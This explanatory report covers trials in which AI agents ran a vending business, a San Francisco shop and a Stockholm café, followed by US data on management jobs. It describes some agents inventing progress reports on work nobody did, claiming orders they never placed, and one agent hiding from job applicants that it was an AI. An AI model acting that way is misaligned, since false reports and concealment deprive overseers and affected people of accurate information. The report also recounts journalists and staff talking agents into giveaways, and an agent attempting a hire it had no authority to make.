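In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in a trial called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without the agent knowing, also posed as the wholesalers.

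Claudius was good at finding suppliers. It quickly found two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk that someone had requested, and it took up an employee's suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order. But the shop lost money. According to Anthropic, when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which one employee had requested as a joke and others then ordered. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it had paid.

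Employees also talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when staff were 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would get rid of the codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

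Claudius's oddest failure lasted about a day. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Then it went back to normal, and Anthropic doesn't know what started or ended the episode. An occasional failure like this is much harder for a company to plan around than a constant one, such as being too generous with customers.

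Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius. It still thought AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon, because most of Claudius's mistakes looked fixable with better tools, instructions and models.

### An AI boss for the AI shopkeeper

The second phase tried those fixes, using Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely ended. By December the business had two machines in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

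One change was to give Claudius a boss. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive and set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back to it and get its approval for financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Cash, the chief executive, refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer, but it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price of an item. Refunding one $10 item costs as much revenue as discounting five of them by 20%, so a shop can cut its discounts by 80% and be no better off if refunds rise. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

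Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had the same blind spots. This matches Liu's coding tests, in which GPT-5-mini gained nothing from having a second GPT-5-mini as its manager. Cash and Claudius also distracted each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

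Anthropic gives more credit to procedures and tools. Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before it answered a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The inventory system always displayed what the shop had paid for each item, and Claudius could collect payment before it placed an order. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, also helped, probably because its job was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's.

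The procedures worked for the same reason that standing rules help human managers. Someone had decided in advance what a good quote looked like, so the agent only had to follow the steps. The effect of each change is hard to separate, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and changed models along the way. Part of the improvement came from customers growing tired of pressing for deals. People still checked purchases, because Anthropic never let the agent make payments itself.

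### Onions and an impostor

The improved shopkeeper did well with customers who dealt with it in good faith. Its remaining failures mostly involved people testing it, and revealed gaps in the procedures.

A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash replied enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference ($60 at $0.80 a pound, for example), and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts.

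Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law either, but most would have wondered why a snack shop should bet on the price of onions. Neither agent raised that question, and the second agent added no protection.

The agents were also poor at working out who had authority. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, Claudius believed, without evidence, an employee who said their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had been elected to the job. Anthropic had to restore Cash.

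In another case, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius's instructions didn't cover theft, so it had to improvise. It tried to recruit that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

Outsiders did more damage when the Wall Street Journal put one of the vending machines in its newsroom. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The free goods included a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco, shop run by artificial intelligence*. Any business open to the public will meet a few people willing to spend days trying to bankrupt it, even though ordinary customers don't do this.

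Later agents may be harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test by about 25 Fortune journalists of another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. One journalist sent it a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff and told it to treat a request as official, but Vendo refused. This is only one attempt, and Vendo was also refusing requests for guns and marijuana at the time, so it may have been reacting to the requests more than to the identity of the person making them.

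Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doubts people could now run the vending machine much better. His company has an interest in that being true. In its own simulated version, the models' average earnings are still far below what it estimates a good strategy could make, which suggests they have room to improve.

### A shop on Union Street

For its next, more ambitious trial, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and watched the shop through security cameras. It designed the brand, commissioned a mural and chose the stock of books, candles, prints and games.

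Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the AI agent, Luna, as effectively the chief executive because it chose the products and set the prices. Luna also had a lot of freedom in deciding what kind of shop to open. But Andon Labs had already decided the shop's purpose, so Luna's job was closer to a store manager's than to that of an executive who also sets the goals.

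Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience, which seems reasonable.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that putting this in the advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The risk of deterring people may be real, but it is also a reason to tell them, since anyone who would turn down a job under an AI manager surely wants to know before accepting. Luna may also have overestimated the risk. In the Philippine hiring experiment, only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, although they were not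 going to work for one.

Many of Luna's mistakes came in routine work. Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently after choosing the wrong location from a menu. It couldn't reproduce its own logo, so the moon's face on the merchandise differed slightly from the one on the wall. Moneywise reports that Luna told NBC why it had picked a certain brand of tea, though the shop sold no tea. Luna emailed a correction within minutes.

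The shop's payment system caused a different kind of problem, because customers had to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they were buying. In June two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy something while Luna was offline, and the employee at the counter wasn't authorised to take their money. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with the agent about two mugs, which arrived broken. Clerks in an ordinary shop handle sales themselves, but Andon Market sent every sale to its manager as if it were an exception, so the whole shop depended on one agent being available.

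### The worker who was late 17 times

In August, Luna became the first AI manager to have a human employee dismissed, as far as Andon Labs knows. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems from Andon Labs' account. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the worker went anyway. On another day, Luna told the worker to stop because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

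Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker themselves, partly because Luna thought the news should come in a conversation.

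This was a failure of reactive management, which ought to be the easiest kind for an agent to take over. Anyone could check the worker's arrival times, the policy already defined what counted as a problem, and no one had to weigh competing goals. A few lines of code that counted late arrivals and sent an alert at the fifth would have caught the problem in the first weeks.

The likely cause is the limited memory of AI agents. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an agent has to store older information in notes and look it up later. Luna responded to individual late arrivals as they happened, but nothing prompted it to go back to the handbook and count them. Andon Labs says the handbook "disappeared" from its memory. Luna could still write new rules, and according to Moneywise it updated the handbook after a camera showed an employee using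 a phone during a quiet period. But if a manager forgets to apply its own rules, staff have a reason to ignore all of them.

Luna may also have been too lenient with the employee, much as Claudius found it hard to refuse customers. The episode doesn't show whether forgetting or leniency was the main cause, because Andon Labs did more than remind Luna of the rule. It also asked whether the employee was still a good fit, which hinted at the answer. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us". If Luna mainly forgot the rule, a scheduled check would be enough to fix the problem. If leniency was the main cause, Andon Labs would have to change the model's instructions or training.

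Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. He is more worried about the opposite problem in the future, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. Luna then moved too quickly, at least by Andon Labs' account, and recommended a replacement who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview.

The staff have given mixed accounts of working for Luna. One told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". A clerk, Felix Carson, told *IEEE Spectrum*, which Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instruction to check something in the back because that would have left the sales floor empty. Luna also mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to pick it up. He still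 called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

None of the staff depended on Luna, their AI manager, for a living. Andon Labs employs them directly, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and says it would block an illegal or unethical decision by the agent. Workers whose income depended on Luna's ratings might have felt differently about its forgetfulness.

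### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. It had a budget of about $21,000. Human baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack.

Mona was good at starting a business. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers. Petersson told Fortune that the café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Setup tasks like these have a clear end, and an agent can do them largely by filling in forms and exchanging emails.

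It was much worse at running the café from day to day. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. According to Andon Labs' own report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it proposed using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame.

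Hanna Petersson, who works for Andon Labs, blamed the context window again. Once an old order had dropped out of it, the agent could no longer take it into account. An ordinary stock-control program avoids this by keeping a count, and Claudius's results improved after Anthropic gave it a better one. The eggs were a different kind of mistake. Someone who had stood in the kitchen would have known there was no stove, but an agent has that information only if somebody writes it down.

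Mona also woke only about every 30 minutes to deal with its messages and tasks, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). This was often enough for ordering pastries but not for handling a queue at the counter, so the baristas ran the café for most of each half hour.

### Where the money went

In its first weeks the café took in more than $5,700, and by May less than $5,000 of its budget was left. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) notes that much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs, so it was too early to judge. Other coverage still reached opposite conclusions. Landymore's article says the agent was driving the café out of business, while PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) three days later.

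Sales have since fallen sharply. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Early sales came to more than $200 a day, so nine purchases would have to average over $20 to match them. Many of the first visitors probably came to see a café run by an AI and didn't come back.

On many days, the agent's token costs (the price of running the model) matched or exceeded the café's takings. With so few purchases, those takings were probably less than about $100 a day, which wouldn't pay a human manager in Stockholm either. An agent that wakes every half hour costs money to run however few customers it has. The café's main problem is that hardly anyone buys anything, which a cheaper model wouldn't solve.

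Andon Market has done no better and had made no profit by September. SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found that its budget had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, a loss of more than $7,000 a month, and that its revenue was far below its token costs. The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, found no other customers, and compared the stock to joke Christmas presents. The shop is well placed to attract passers-by, so its choice of products may well be at fault.

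KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) includes a photograph of the checkout screen showing an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If this is the remaining budget, the shop has been losing money about twice as fast since September. If it is total sales since April, the shop has taken in roughly $110 a day, which would not be good news either for a shop with a three-year lease.

Luna had identified the risk 13 days after the opening, when it wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that some customers came out of curiosity about AI and that this wouldn't sustain a three-year lease. It was right, but it didn't find a product that people would come back for. Many agents in simulated businesses failed in the same way, forecasting a problem but not acting on the forecast in time.

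### Staff that report work they haven't done

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried the idea with office work by founding a company called HurumoAI. He told Scientific American that every co-founder and employee except him was an AI agent. The agents gave him progress updates on work that nobody had done.

Invented updates are worse for a manager than silence, because a manager who hears nothing will eventually ask what is going on, while a false report that testing is finished removes the reason to ask. Vendo, the agent that bought supplies for Fortune's conference, also invented updates. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several and noted that it had obtained items it had never ordered. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the goods arrived barely in time.

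A company can guard against an agent's invented reports by having software check the results directly. For example, an order counts as placed when the supplier's confirmation arrives, and code counts as finished when the tests pass. Checking is harder for work that leaves no such record, such as a conversation with a possible investor. In Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Ratliff also discusses a human employee who reported to AI managers. A person in that position has little reliable information if a manager's account of the company is invented.

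### How much the trials show

These trials make the agents look better than they are. People stocked the shelves, approved purchases, reviewed the dismissal and rescued the agents from awkward situations. Anthropic acknowledges that its three agents needed a lot of this help. The businesses also got free publicity that an ordinary shop could not expect.

Other features make the agents look worse. Anthropic's employees and the Journal's reporters were trying to trick them. Most of the results come from outdated models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.6. By December, Andon Market's checkout screen named Claude Fable 5.2 as the model behind Luna, but it is too soon to know whether the change has helped. No one gave a person the same lease, budget and instruction for comparison. Many human owners lose money in a new shop's first year, so the losses alone don't show that an AI manager is worse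 than an ordinary human one.

Andon Labs also gains from attention, whatever the results. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool for the startup, and the company says it never expected a profit. In September it opened Pion, the platform behind its businesses, to outside users as a research preview with a waiting list. It describes Pion as an agent that can run any company autonomously, with access to email, phone and banking, and says the aim is to make many more experiments possible. Andon Labs gets publicity from funny mistakes and customers from successes, so the public may hear less about the uneventful weeks. It has been fairly open about its failures, though, and much of what is known about the forgotten handbook and the exploding eggs comes from its own reports.

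Even so, the mistakes repeat across different models and businesses. Claudius, Luna and Mona each found suppliers and set up a working business with little help, then lost track of their own policies or orders. Project Vend, the only trial that clearly improved, did so after people gave the agent procedures and better records. Lukas Petersson himself says that agents do better with simpler operations. He expects an AI to be able to run something like Walmart in about two years, but nobody has yet shown that one can run a single profitable shop on a busy street.

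A more informative trial would start with a business that already works. Petersson suggests that large companies build a "shadow copy" in which an AI makes decisions alongside the real managers, but the AI's decisions aren't carried out. This is cheap and would quickly show how often the agent makes mistakes like ordering eggs for a kitchen with no stove. But it can't show how customers or staff would have responded to the agent's decisions, and the agent would never have to deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

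In July 2026, the AI company Skyfall AI announced a bolder plan to buy an existing firm and install an AI as its chief executive. Such a firm would have years of accounts, regular customers who weren't there for the novelty, and staff who had worked for a human boss, so a sudden change in its results would be better evidence of the AI's effect than the losses of a new shop. But it would still be only one firm, and a buyer who wanted the experiment to succeed could give the firm extra help. The experiment would also have to run for about three years to detect gains as slow as those that Bandiera and colleagues found, and no AI agent has yet run a business for that long.

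## What has happened to management jobs

The number of managers in the United States has risen. A company can employ fewer managers without putting an AI agent in charge, by having software do part of their work and dividing the rest among fewer people. If many companies were doing this, the number should be falling.

### How many managers there are

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker*, 21.2 million Americans worked in management occupations in the third quarter of 2026, 285,000 more than a year earlier. Total employment fell by 692,000 over the same period. The annual figures below come from the bureau's *Employed persons by occupation, sex, and age* and, for 2025, from its *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

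| Period | Managers in work (millions) | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20.9 | 13.0% |
| 2024 | 20.7 | 12.8% |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 12.8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 20.9 | 12.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 21.2 | 13.0% |

The bureau updates its population estimates every January, which can shift the counts from one year to the next. The shares are less sensitive to these updates and have barely changed.

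This total could still hide a fall in the number of middle managers, because the bureau doesn't count them separately. Its management category includes 1.8 million chief executives and 820,000 farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers. More than a quarter of the category is "managers, all other". The bureau also classes many junior managers with the people they supervise. For example, its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 812,210 first-line supervisors of building and mining workers in its construction category. A building firm could therefore remove a layer of site supervisors without changing the number of managers in the statistics.

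Any hidden fall in management jobs is most likely in office work. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services normally add jobs outside recessions, but lost jobs on net over the previous three years while the economy grew.

Managers have also found it slightly harder to stay in work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 587,000 unemployed managers in March 2026, up from 473,000 a year earlier. Their unemployment rate rose from 2.2% to 2.7%, while the rate for all workers rose from 4.2% to 4.3%. Managers are still much less likely than other workers to be unemployed.

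### Fewer vacancies

Job adverts have fallen far more. Quartz reports that American adverts for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than in April 2022, based on data from the workforce analytics firm Revelio Labs.

April 2022 was the peak of a hiring boom, so later figures look low by comparison. Openings in the technology industry are down 45% from their 2022 peak, according to the investor Tunguz, and most of those jobs aren't in management. In another Revelio analysis, which The Wealth Advisor cites, job adverts fell by 43% for middle managers and 57% for senior leaders during a slowdown in white-collar hiring. A general hiring slump explains this pattern better than AI does, since few people would say that AI was replacing senior leaders faster than middle managers.

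Adverts can also fall while the number of managers stays the same. Suppose a company has 100 managers, 15 of them leave each year, and it advertises every vacancy. If other firms stop hiring, perhaps only nine will leave the next year. The company's adverts fall by 40%, but it still has 100 managers. Adverts and employment in the United States have roughly followed this pattern.

Employers have kept looking for people who can lead. Revelio Labs' *AI is increasing the value of leadership* (2026) finds that the number of adverts mentioning leadership skills fell by 8% in a year, compared with 20% for other adverts. The share of adverts that mention these skills rose most for middle managers, by 3.2 percentage points. Adverts that mention leadership now offer about 40% more pay than others at the same seniority, up from around zero in mid-2023. Revelio reads this as a sign of scarcity, but the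 premium has grown so fast that it probably also reflects a change in which jobs employers advertise.

### Larger teams for a few managers

If companies are removing managers, the ones who remain should have more people reporting to them. In the United States, the polling firm Gallup found that the average manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 (Harter, *Span of Control*). The average has grown by nearly 50% since Gallup first measured it in 2013. Fortune (2026) wrote that it had nearly doubled and credited the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the data come from Gallup, which reports the smaller increase.

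Most managers haven't seen this change. The median team has stayed at five or six people, and two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten. Gallup attributes much of the latest rise in the average to teams of 25 or more, whose share of all teams grew by two percentage points to 13%. If the additional large teams have 50 people each and would otherwise have had six, they add 0.02 × 44 = 0.9 to the average, which would account for most of the 1.2 increase.

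Some companies have therefore given a minority of managers very large teams, while the typical manager's job looks much the same as before. The growth in team size since 2013 began long before language models could help run a team.

### Employees who report cuts

People usually cite a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry as evidence that companies are cutting managers. *Workforce 2025* (Korn Ferry, 2025) found that 41% of employees said their organisation had, in the report's words, "slashed management layers". The figure was 44% in the United States. The survey covered more than 15,000 professionals, from entry-level staff to chief executives, in countries including the United States, Germany, India and Japan.

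Korn Ferry (2026) repeated the survey with more than 16,000 people and reported that 42% of organisations had cut management roles in the past year. This may not be the same question as before, since a company can cut managers without removing a layer. The 42% is also a share of the people surveyed, which may differ from the share of organisations. If one company with 10,000 staff cuts managers and nine companies with 1,000 staff each do not, 53% of employees work for a company that has cut managers, but only 10% of the companies have done so.

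These percentages also leave out companies that added managers, and they don't distinguish cuts by cause. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) quoted the 41% in June 2026, but Korn Ferry had published that figure in April 2025, so it describes decisions that companies made when few of them used agents. Goldman's article does describe the trend as far from mainstream.

Many executives expect more cuts. In a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group, 38% expected AI to bring fewer middle managers and 36% expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders (Tilo, 2026, *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*). Only 4% expected cuts among top executives.

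Expectations like these have been too high before. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of a McKinsey survey. In the earlier round, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In this year's, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change in employment because of AI.

### Gartner's forecast for 2026

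In October 2024, the research firm Gartner (2024) forecast that by the end of 2026 a fifth of organisations would have used AI to remove layers of hierarchy, and that these organisations would have cut over half of the middle management jobs they had when the forecast came out.

Some accounts of Gartner's forecast leave out that it applies to 20% of organisations. *Gartner unveils top predictions for IT organisations and users in 2025* (2024), a summary by the department store association IADS, begins with the elimination of 50% of middle management positions by 2029 and mentions the 20% further down. If a fifth of organisations employ a fifth of all middle managers and cut just over half of them, about 10% of middle management jobs disappear. Without the 20%, the forecast sounds as if half of all such jobs will disappear.

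Even the correct version of the forecast looks wrong, with less than a month left to run. For it to come true, a fifth of organisations must have used AI to halve their middle management, but only 14% of McKinsey's respondents say AI has shrunk their workforce at all. Some organisations could have cut managers and hired other people instead, which the survey would miss, but probably too few have done so to make the forecast right.

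American job figures also give little support to Gartner's forecast. If half of the country's managers are middle managers, a 10% cut would have removed about a million jobs, but the number of managers has grown by more than half a million since 2024. The forecast wasn't limited to the United States, but it is hard to see which other country would make up the difference.

Gartner estimates that 75% to 80% of its past predictions have come true, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anyone checking this prediction will have to decide how much AI a company must use before a reorganisation counts as flattening by AI.

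### Why companies cut managers

Companies were removing middle managers before AI agents could do any of their work. Korn Ferry's *A World with No Managers?* cites data from the job tracker Live Data Technologies showing that middle managers made up 31.5% of all layoffs in 2023, up from an average of 22% from 2018 to 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

Some of the best-known cuts had an ordinary explanation. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said its plan to raise the ratio of workers to supervisors by 15% was meant to reduce bureaucracy. An office with 100 workers and ten managers could roughly meet that target by cutting one or two managers, or by keeping all ten and hiring 15 more workers. Citigroup went from 13 layers of management to eight, and the parcel company UPS cut 12,000 managerial jobs.

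Companies also had economic reasons to cut costs. Interest rates had risen, many firms had hired heavily after the pandemic, and in the spring of 2025 JPMorgan Chase put the odds of an American recession that year at 60%. CFO Dive reported the Korn Ferry survey's findings in that context, as one of several ways firms were protecting their profits.

In 2026 some chief executives began to name AI as the reason for job cuts. The internet company Cloudflare cut about 20% of its staff while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those cut were "measurers", by which he meant middle managers and people in finance, legal work, internal audit and revenue accounting. He kept engineers and salespeople, and said the company had a record number of open positions.

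Cloudflare had record revenue, so it was probably not short of money, but it could still have had more support staff than it needed. Prince's label covers accountants and lawyers as well as managers, so it doesn't show how many managers lost their jobs.

Block is a harder case because it explicitly plans to replace middle managers with AI. But it made its cuts before the system was fully working, so it must have based at least some of them on what it expected the software to do. People also cite restructuring at Meta, which Goldman lists alongside Citigroup, CrowdStrike and GitLab, as evidence that AI is flattening management.

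A cut in management jobs can be linked to AI in several ways. AI may already be doing the managers' work, or the company may expect it to do so soon. The company may want to spend the managers' salaries on AI. Or it may be cutting jobs for other reasons and cite AI because that sounds better to investors than admitting it hired too many people. Only the first case, in which AI already does the work, is automation, and announcements rarely make clear which case applies.

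Comparing companies is more informative than relying on what they say. For the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), Liu and Webber combined job adverts with a Census Bureau survey of businesses. They found no sign that firms or industries that had adopted more AI were advertising fewer jobs, and concluded that AI wasn't causing even a modest part of the national slowdown. But they looked at the total number of adverts, so a firm that replaced adverts for project managers with the same number for engineers would show no change.

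Research by the bank Goldman Sachs looks less reassuring. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that in a few American industries that use a lot of AI, output per worker is rising fast while payrolls shrink. Both findings can be true, because a few industries may be losing jobs without affecting the average, and a company can shrink its payroll through layoffs or unfilled vacancies while still advertising for other kinds of worker.

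Goldman Sachs also found that wider job losses from technology tend to come in recessions. A company that suspects it needs only eight of its ten managers may put off cutting the other two while profits are good. If companies are doing this now, the steady number of managers reflects a growing economy, and the next downturn will be a better test of AI's effect on management jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) also suggest, in *1m+ missing jobs*, that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

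### What exposure scores leave out

Economists often estimate how much AI could affect an occupation by rating how far AI could do or speed up each of its tasks, then combining the ratings into an exposure score.

A job can get a high score even if the tasks AI can do take up less than half of the working week. Suppose a manager has 20 listed tasks and AI can do ten of them, such as drafting the budget, writing reports and arranging shifts. The simplest score would be 50%, but if those ten tasks take ten hours of a 40-hour week, AI could free only a quarter of the manager's time. The chief executives Mintzberg followed spent most of their time in meetings, and a list of the documents they produced would have missed much of what they did there.

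The score also doesn't show whether AI will replace people or make them more useful. Revelio found that demand for leadership skills rose more in adverts for jobs with higher exposure, and suggests that people in these jobs now spend more time checking AI's output, dealing with exceptions and directing work. Employers may instead have stopped advertising junior jobs in exposed occupations, so that the remaining adverts are for more senior people. Only the first explanation would mean more management work.

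A single score for managers also averages together very different jobs. The 2025 figures include about 1.2 million food service managers and 1.2 million construction managers, but only 327,000 human resources managers. AI that writes excellent reports will affect these groups unequally.

Tests that ask an AI model to produce a piece of managerial work have a related weakness, because they score only the finished product. A model might produce a better departmental budget than most managers, given the right figures. But the manager also has to find out that the maintenance team has padded its request, tell the head of sales that she is getting less than she asked for, and explain the overspend in October. The tests still show which part of the job a manager could hand over, but the hours saved depend on how much of the manager's time went into making the spreadsheet.

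### Controllers with less reporting to do

A study of financial controllers shows what managers do with time that software frees up (Van Doorn et al., *Journal of Management Studies*, 2022; summarised in Yokoi, 2023). Controllers are middle managers who collect financial information for senior executives and make sure the rest of the company follows financial policy.

Van Doorn and colleagues looked at two tasks that companies had automated to some extent, reporting and budgeting. Reporting follows clear rules, since controllers collect the same information and present it in the same way each time. Budgeting involves more uncertainty, because controllers have to anticipate how the business will change and understand what senior executives want. The researchers then examined how far the controllers took part in making strategy, the kind of work managers are supposed to move on to once software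 takes over routine tasks.

In companies that had automated reporting, controllers who were newer to the role became more involved in strategy, and long-serving ones became less involved. The pattern was reversed in companies that had automated budgeting.

Yokoi suggests that newer controllers adapted more easily to losing their reports because their ideas of the job were less fixed. But budgeting software left part of the work to people, and the experienced controllers knew which part. Newer ones may have spent the time they saved on working out where they were still needed.

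The usual promise that automation will free managers for strategy therefore held for only some controllers in each case. A company that automates reporting may have to explicitly give its veterans new responsibilities, and one that automates budgeting may have to train its newcomers. The study measured what controllers did but not how many of them companies employed. It also predates ChatGPT, and a current agent could take over more of the budgeting than the software of that time did.

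### Work after the managers have gone

Korn Ferry describes a designer whose project needed a meeting that nobody was there to call. His boss had lost his job a month earlier, and his boss's boss the year before. The designer now reported to an executive who didn't know the details of the project.

In the 2026 survey, 39% of employees said that a lack of managers left them without direction, and 61% said they were doing the work of more than one role. Of the managers who remained, 55% said they were exhausted. Software had not obviously reduced workloads, since 52% of those who described themselves as weary of AI said that it had increased their work.

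Some of the managers' work moves up to executives. In the 2025 survey, 72% of senior executives in the United States said they were stretched beyond their capabilities, compared with 47% of their peers worldwide. Lazarus (2025), in *Executives are drowning. Blame the vanishing middle management layer*, attributes the strain to the loss of middle managers. But the American figure for cuts was only three points above the global one, so the difference in cuts can explain little of the 25-point gap between executives.

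Surveys like these also can't show that delayering caused the exhaustion. Companies that cut managers are often in trouble already, and their staff would be under pressure anyway. Korn Ferry also sells advice on organising companies and managing staff.

Gallup found that nearly all managers (97%) do some work of their own besides managing, and that the median manager spends 40% of the week on it. Managers who spend more than that are less engaged, and the gap widens as their teams grow. Large teams have little effect on the engagement of managers who work on site with their staff, but more on that of managers who work remotely or partly from home.

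The main constraint is the time managers have left for their staff. Gallup recommends a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each person every week. This takes at most three hours for a manager with six direct reports, but about 6 to 12.5 hours for one with 25. If the manager with 25 reports works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them on other work, 30-minute conversations would take up about half of the remaining time.

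About 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were highly engaged, whatever the size of their team. Among other employees, 25% were engaged. Part of this gap may exist because people who like their jobs also think better of their boss's feedback. Companies could have AI write the feedback, but Kate Niederhoffer of the coaching company BetterUp says in Fortune that employees think less of managers they believe are using AI for praise or constructive criticism.

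Whether delayering makes people leave is less clear. Gallup reports that more managers are looking for other jobs than a few years ago, and that the link between engagement and staff turnover in teams of 20 or more varies by industry. Hoffman and Tadelis found fewer resignations under managers with better people skills, so companies that leave managers no time to use those skills may lose staff. In a weak job market, though, unhappy employees may stay until hiring recovers.

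Flattening may reduce the supply of future managers for longer. If a company with 1,000 workers doubles its span of control from ten to 20, it needs 50 front-line managers instead of 100. Each worker then has half the chance of promotion, and the company has half as many front-line managers to choose from when it needs a director. Gartner warned in its forecast that flattening could break the ways junior staff learn, but this got much less attention than the 20% figure.

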